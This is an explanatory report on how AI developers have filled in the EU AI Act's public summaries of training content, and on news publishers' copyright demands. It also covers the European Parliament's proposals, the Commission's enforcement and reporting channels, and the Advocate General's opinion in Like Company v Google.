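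For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for Summaries in January 2026, within the first half-year of the requirement. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller organisations, and a Microsoft file for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but lacked its title.

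They graded all five documents with 242 questions, each scored as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient and weighted by importance. They gave separate grades for transparency, meaning how clearly and completely the company had filled in the form, and usefulness, meaning how easily people could find, understand and act on the answers. Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft did not answer a question about whether it had trained the model on public data. It wrote instead that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

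A company can get a high grade for filling in the form well even if a newspaper's website is not listed in it. According to Maynard, the developers of Apertus and two of the other models reported no crawling of their own, so they had no domains to list. To find out whether Apertus was trained on its articles, a newspaper has to search the datasets that the Summary names.

The large companies later published Summaries, mostly without the details that publishers wanted. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 Summaries by 7 August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without specifying a version, so rightsholders could not look up what those providers had used. The researchers found the Summary pages of Google, Anthropic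 and Mistral almost by accident, and had to follow several links to reach OpenAI's, on a general help page about the AI Act.

OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) in September, a day before the model's release. In the field for domain names, OpenAI named no domains but wrote that the most relevant sources "include academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", along with government resources, document-sharing services, "community and general-interest sites" and regional portals. It did not list news as a type of source, although the Template gives news sites and press publications as examples. The only dataset it named is Common Crawl. The stated crawling period begins in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so someone else's crawler presumably collected some of this material.

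A publisher can still learn a few useful things from OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply a site's robots.txt instructions for GPTBot, its training crawler, to public web datasets as well as to its own crawling. This goes beyond what OpenAI promised by signing the Code, because the drafters had deleted the measure on data scraped by others. But a newspaper that blocked GPTBot in 2023 cannot learn from the disclosure whether OpenAI discarded the copies it had already collected.

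On licensing, OpenAI ticked a box it had added itself, marked "Other", instead of "yes" or "no". It explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content and access to unpublished material such as archives, and that it does not pursue them "solely for access to publicly available data". A newspaper whose articles are all publicly available should therefore not expect OpenAI to pay just to train on them. It would do better to offer its archive or the right to display its journalism in ChatGPT.

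Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is even less specific. It covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and dates from July 2026, although Google had put the first of these models on the market in November 2025. Google named no public dataset, not even Common Crawl, and described both its datasets and its crawled domains as coming from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". The most practical entry for publishers concerns Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites refuse the use of their content to train the models behind the Gemini app and Google's business platform. In that entry, Google did not mention AI Overviews, the product that worries the EPC most.

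Google has been more open in the past. According to Hugging Face, Google DeepMind published the 20 largest domains in MassiveWeb, one of its training datasets, in 2021. Together they supplied 15% of the data. A list of sectors does not meet the template's requirement on any natural reading, because the form requires domain names, gives "example.com" as an example and suggests a downloadable file. A company that names only sectors is probably relying on the Commission's explanatory notice, which is much less clear and describes a list "in a summarised narrative form".

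In its Summary for Ministral 3 8B, the French developer Mistral (2026) entered "NA" for the name of its crawler, while stating that its crawlers are designed to respect robots.txt. Without the name, a newspaper can use that file to refuse Mistral's crawler only by refusing every crawler the file doesn't name, including any that bring it readers.

By the start of December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had counted 80 Summaries in its *GPAI Training Transparency* and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that, in its preliminary view, should have a Summary but do not. The best grades, mostly A or A+, went to open models such as Apertus and those of the French company Pleias. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and most of Anthropic's models a C and a D+. Publishers can therefore learn least about the training of the most widely used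 chatbots, which are also the most likely to draw readers away from their websites.

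## After the companies signed: the publishers' demands and the answers, August 2025 to December 2026

The coalition of rightsholders ended its July 2025 statement by calling on the Commission to revisit the Code, the Guidelines and the Template and to enforce Article 53 "in a meaningful way". It also wanted the European Parliament and the member states to challenge the "unsatisfactory process" behind the three documents. It proposed no new wording and set no deadline, so it is hard to say what would meet these demands. The demand for enforcement also came early, because the AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models until August 2026. For the first year, publishers depended largely on what companies had agreed to do.

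### Who signed, and a dispute with Meta

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it made none of the copyright promises. Article 53 still applies to Meta and xAI.

In October 2026 the European Publishers Council complained about new commercial terms that Meta planned for businesses with Meta accounts. The EPC read the terms as letting Meta scrape news sites and train its AI products on their content. Publishers would have to accept this or lose access to platforms where they reach readers. The EPC wrote to the Commission more than once. Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November and then delayed them again. But the EPC said the existing terms also left publishers unsure what Meta could do with their content.

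Terms like these could undermine an opt-out whether or not a company has signed the Code. If a newspaper has given permission by accepting the terms of its advertising account, the company doesn't need the text and data mining exception. Meta may not have intended to claim such a broad permission, and a court might not uphold it. Angela Mills Wade, the EPC's executive director, said only that Meta "appears" to be claiming it.

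### Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament responded at length in *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, a resolution it adopted on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Axel Voss, a German member from the centre-right EPP group, led the work on it. The resolution is not binding. Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, so it mostly asked the Commission to act.

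Parliament was less critical of the Code than the coalition had been. It welcomed the "direction of travel" of the copyright chapter while noting "remaining shortcomings", and it did not repeat the complaint about the drafting process. It praised the chapter for commitments on "dataset documentation", although none of the chapter's five measures contains such a commitment. But it asked signatories to publish their copyright policies and handle complaints within set times, requirements the drafters had left out. It also wanted the Commission to update the Code, the Guidelines and the Template regularly, and the AI Office to enforce the copyright chapter "robustly".

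On training data, Parliament went much further than the AI Act. In the introductory part of the resolution, it called for an itemised list of every protected work a company had used. It also declared that merely identifying other people's content does not reveal a trade secret, close to what the EPC had argued in March 2025. Parliament was more cautious in the operative paragraphs, where it recommended that the Commission keep working with companies and others to "improve the template", and that companies give their documentation to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office.

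Under Parliament's plan, the intermediary would tell rightsholders when a company had used their work. This would address the trade-secret problem better than a longer public list, because a newspaper would learn about the use of its own articles without the AI company's competitors seeing its other sources. The system would be harder to run for books and photographs than for newspapers. Copyright arises without registration, so the intermediary would often not know whom to notify, whereas an article collected from a newspaper's website at least has a domain name that points to the publisher.

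Parliament also wanted publishers to have full control over AI uses beyond training, including the retrieval of articles to answer users' questions. It asked the Commission to assess ways of making AI companies compensate news outlets whose traffic and revenue they demonstrably divert. *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector*, a European Parliament press release, says such outlets "should be fully compensated", but the resolution refers to "fair, proportionate" compensation and asks the Commission to propose a mechanism only "where appropriate".

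### The presumption of use

One of Parliament's proposals, a rebuttable presumption of use, addresses the newspaper's lack of evidence. If a company had not fully met its transparency duties, a court would assume that it had used the newspaper's articles unless the company showed otherwise. The presumption would cover retrieval as well as training, and a company that lost would pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs.

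In *The EP report on copyright and GenAI sends an important signal*, the EPC welcomed the idea because rightsholders "currently lack the tools to detect and enforce misuse", but said some details of the report needed further work. It described licensing, supported by reliable data, as the only approach that could work at scale. In June 2026 it joined the SPUR Coalition, a group of publishers and media organisations trying to develop practical arrangements with AI companies.

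One argument against the presumption is that it makes companies prove a negative. This is not very persuasive for a newspaper's own website, since a company that keeps proper records can search its training data for the domain. It is more persuasive for articles that other sites have copied, because the company would have to search for the text itself. It is also more persuasive for retrieval, which happens continuously and would require a log of everything a product had fetched.

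Parliament's wording also makes the presumption very broad. The operative paragraph does not require any sign that the company could have obtained the work, so read literally it would cover an unpublished manuscript in a novelist's drawer. The introductory part is narrower, applying the presumption "under certain conditions" and to "any relevant" work. The Commission could build on that by requiring a publisher to show, for example, that its articles were on the open web or in Common Crawl when the company collected its data.

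What triggers the presumption would matter even more. Parliament tied the presumption to the transparency obligations "set out in this resolution", which seem to include the itemised list, and not to those in the AI Act. A company could therefore fill in the Template correctly and still face the presumption. Nearly every large model would fall under it at first, and companies could avoid it only by providing a list that the Act does not require. A presumption tied to the Template would be more modest and probably easier to defend. A company could avoid it by publishing the domain names that the Template already asks for.

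Either version of the presumption would establish only that a company had used the articles, not that the use was illegal, although Parliament wrote as if the legal consequences of infringement would follow. If the text and data mining exception covers training, a newspaper that had never opted out would usually gain nothing by proving that a company had used its open website. The presumption would help most where a newspaper could also show when it opted out, and it would help more if the company then had to prove that it had made its copies before that date.

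### What the Commission promised

The European Commission replied in writing, apparently in the spring of 2026, since it described a document due in June as still to come. It listed the paragraph on the presumption among those it was answering, but did not mention the presumption itself. It described what the Template requires and again recommended that companies voluntarily tell rightsholders about particular domains. It also promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" that would help rightsholders get the information they need to license their work and enforce their rights.

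It also promised to investigate how to strengthen rightsholders' position when companies misuse their work in training, and whether new measures could make licences easier to agree. While preparing its review of the 2019 copyright directive, it would examine the effects of the text and data mining exceptions. It would also look at whether the press publishers' right had helped publishers to license their content, and whether existing law could limit the harm when AI answers replace visits to news sites. By the autumn it was holding the copyright consultation for which Creative Commons prepared its notes.

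The Commission promised to study these problems but did not commit to new legislation on any of them. Still, it accepted more of the publishers' case than its defence of the Template in July 2025 would suggest, because it would not need to look for "complementary mechanisms" if the Summary already gave rightsholders what they needed.

The coalition's demand to revisit the package has had less effect on the texts themselves. The Commission said it would review the Template "where necessary" in the light of experience and that it intended to update the Code, but it gave no date for either. Its announcement at the start of enforcement in August 2026 did not mention a revised Template. Revising the Template would not help much while large companies leave out the domain names that the current version requires. Lowering the threshold from the top 10% of domains to the top 50% would add nothing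 to a Summary that names none. The more urgent question for publishers is whether the AI Office will require companies to complete the current form.

### Enforcement, and who can complain

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to correct a breach and, as a last resort, restrict the model or take it off the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines would go to the EU, so a newspaper would still have to sue for compensation.

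Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before 2 August 2025. This delays disclosure about the chatbots that first alarmed publishers. The AI Office can already act on newer models. It has said it will check whether Summaries conform to the Template, but not whether a company used a particular work. It could therefore order a company to name the largest domains in its training data, which would help a national newspaper, but a regional paper would still not know whether the company had used its articles.

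A newspaper that thinks a Summary is inadequate has no clear formal way to complain. The Commission opened three reporting channels in August, and the Code provides a fourth.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or company | Providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model | Providers of those models |
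| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or models | Possible breaches of the Act |
| Complaints under the Code | Rightsholders | Breaches of the Code's copyright chapter, judged by the signatory itself |

The difference between a system and a model shuts most publishers out. ChatGPT is an AI system, the product that people use, while GPT-6 Astra is a model. Article 53 places duties on providers of models, but the European Commission describes the Complaint Tool as a way to report providers of systems. The same company often provides both, and the AI Office might accept a complaint about a model through the tool, but publishers cannot count on it. They can also write to the AI Office, as the EPC has often written to the Commission, but that gives them no formal status in any investigation.

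Article 89 of the Act gives downstream providers the right to complain about the company whose model they use. They can allege any infringement of the Act, not only one that affects their own product. A media group that has built a search assistant for its archive on an OpenAI model probably qualifies. The large groups in the EPC are better placed to use this route than a small newspaper that has built nothing, but they would be complaining about one of their own suppliers.

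The Whistleblower Tool could produce better evidence than the other tools, since employees may know what went into a model. But the AI Office treats the information as confidential, so a publisher might never see it. When the European Commission announced these tools, it did not announce proceedings against any company. The obvious place for the AI Office to start is the state of the Summaries, because it can check whether a field contains domain names without ruling on copyright or having access to the training data.

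### Like Company v Google

Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 in Like Company's case against Google showed how a publisher fares without evidence about training. The alleged infringements ran from June 2023 to May 2024. The company's example was a July 2023 article about the singer Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that when someone asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep and the worries of critics, none of which appeared in the article.

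The example is poor evidence of training. The question already mentioned Kozsó, the dolphins, the lake and the website, so a model could have invented a plausible answer without having seen the article. Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, told the Court that it was only one illustration of a broader problem, Courthouse News reported. Szpunar saw no evidence of a broader problem with training, but he thought Gemini had "presumably" used the articles for the chatbot's answers.

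His finding supports the EPC's basic complaint that a publisher can get as far as the EU's highest court without knowing what a company trained on. It does not mean that Google left the articles out of its training data. It also does not show that the Template has failed, because the events took place before any company had to publish a Summary. A Summary like the one Google later published for Gemini 3 Pro would not have helped, since it names no websites. A full list of the top 10% of domains might have helped, if it had included a regional Hungarian portal.

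However, more transparency would probably not have helped Like Company win this argument. According to Rijo, the company confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in the articles. It relied only on the press publishers' right, which in Szpunar's view does not cover training. A publisher that holds the copyright in its journalists' articles could bring a different claim, and evidence of training and the date of its opt-out could decide that case.

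Szpunar's view of the answers themselves was more favourable to publishers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, he thought that a chatbot that retrieves an article may infringe the publisher's right of reproduction if it got round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. He considered the company that runs the chatbot responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license articles they make freely available. Szpunar also thought that paraphrasing an article does not automatically make an answer lawful.

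Evidence is easier to find here than in a dispute about training. A newspaper can put questions to the chatbot, save the answers and compare them with its articles, and its server records may show whether a crawler got past a barrier. But the legal test is still hard to meet. Anyone may repeat facts, and Szpunar did not think the dolphin answer met the test. A chatbot could therefore reword facts from an open news site without its provider owing the publisher anything, even if many readers stopped visiting the site. Robots.txt may not count as an effective barrier either, because it is only a request.

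The European Publishers Council welcomed "important elements" of the opinion the same day, but questioned whether part of Szpunar's interpretation would affect publishers' ability to control and license the use of their journalism by AI services. Parliament had wanted retrieval to require publishers' express consent, but under Szpunar's test many answers would not require it. The judges began deliberating after the opinion and will rule later.
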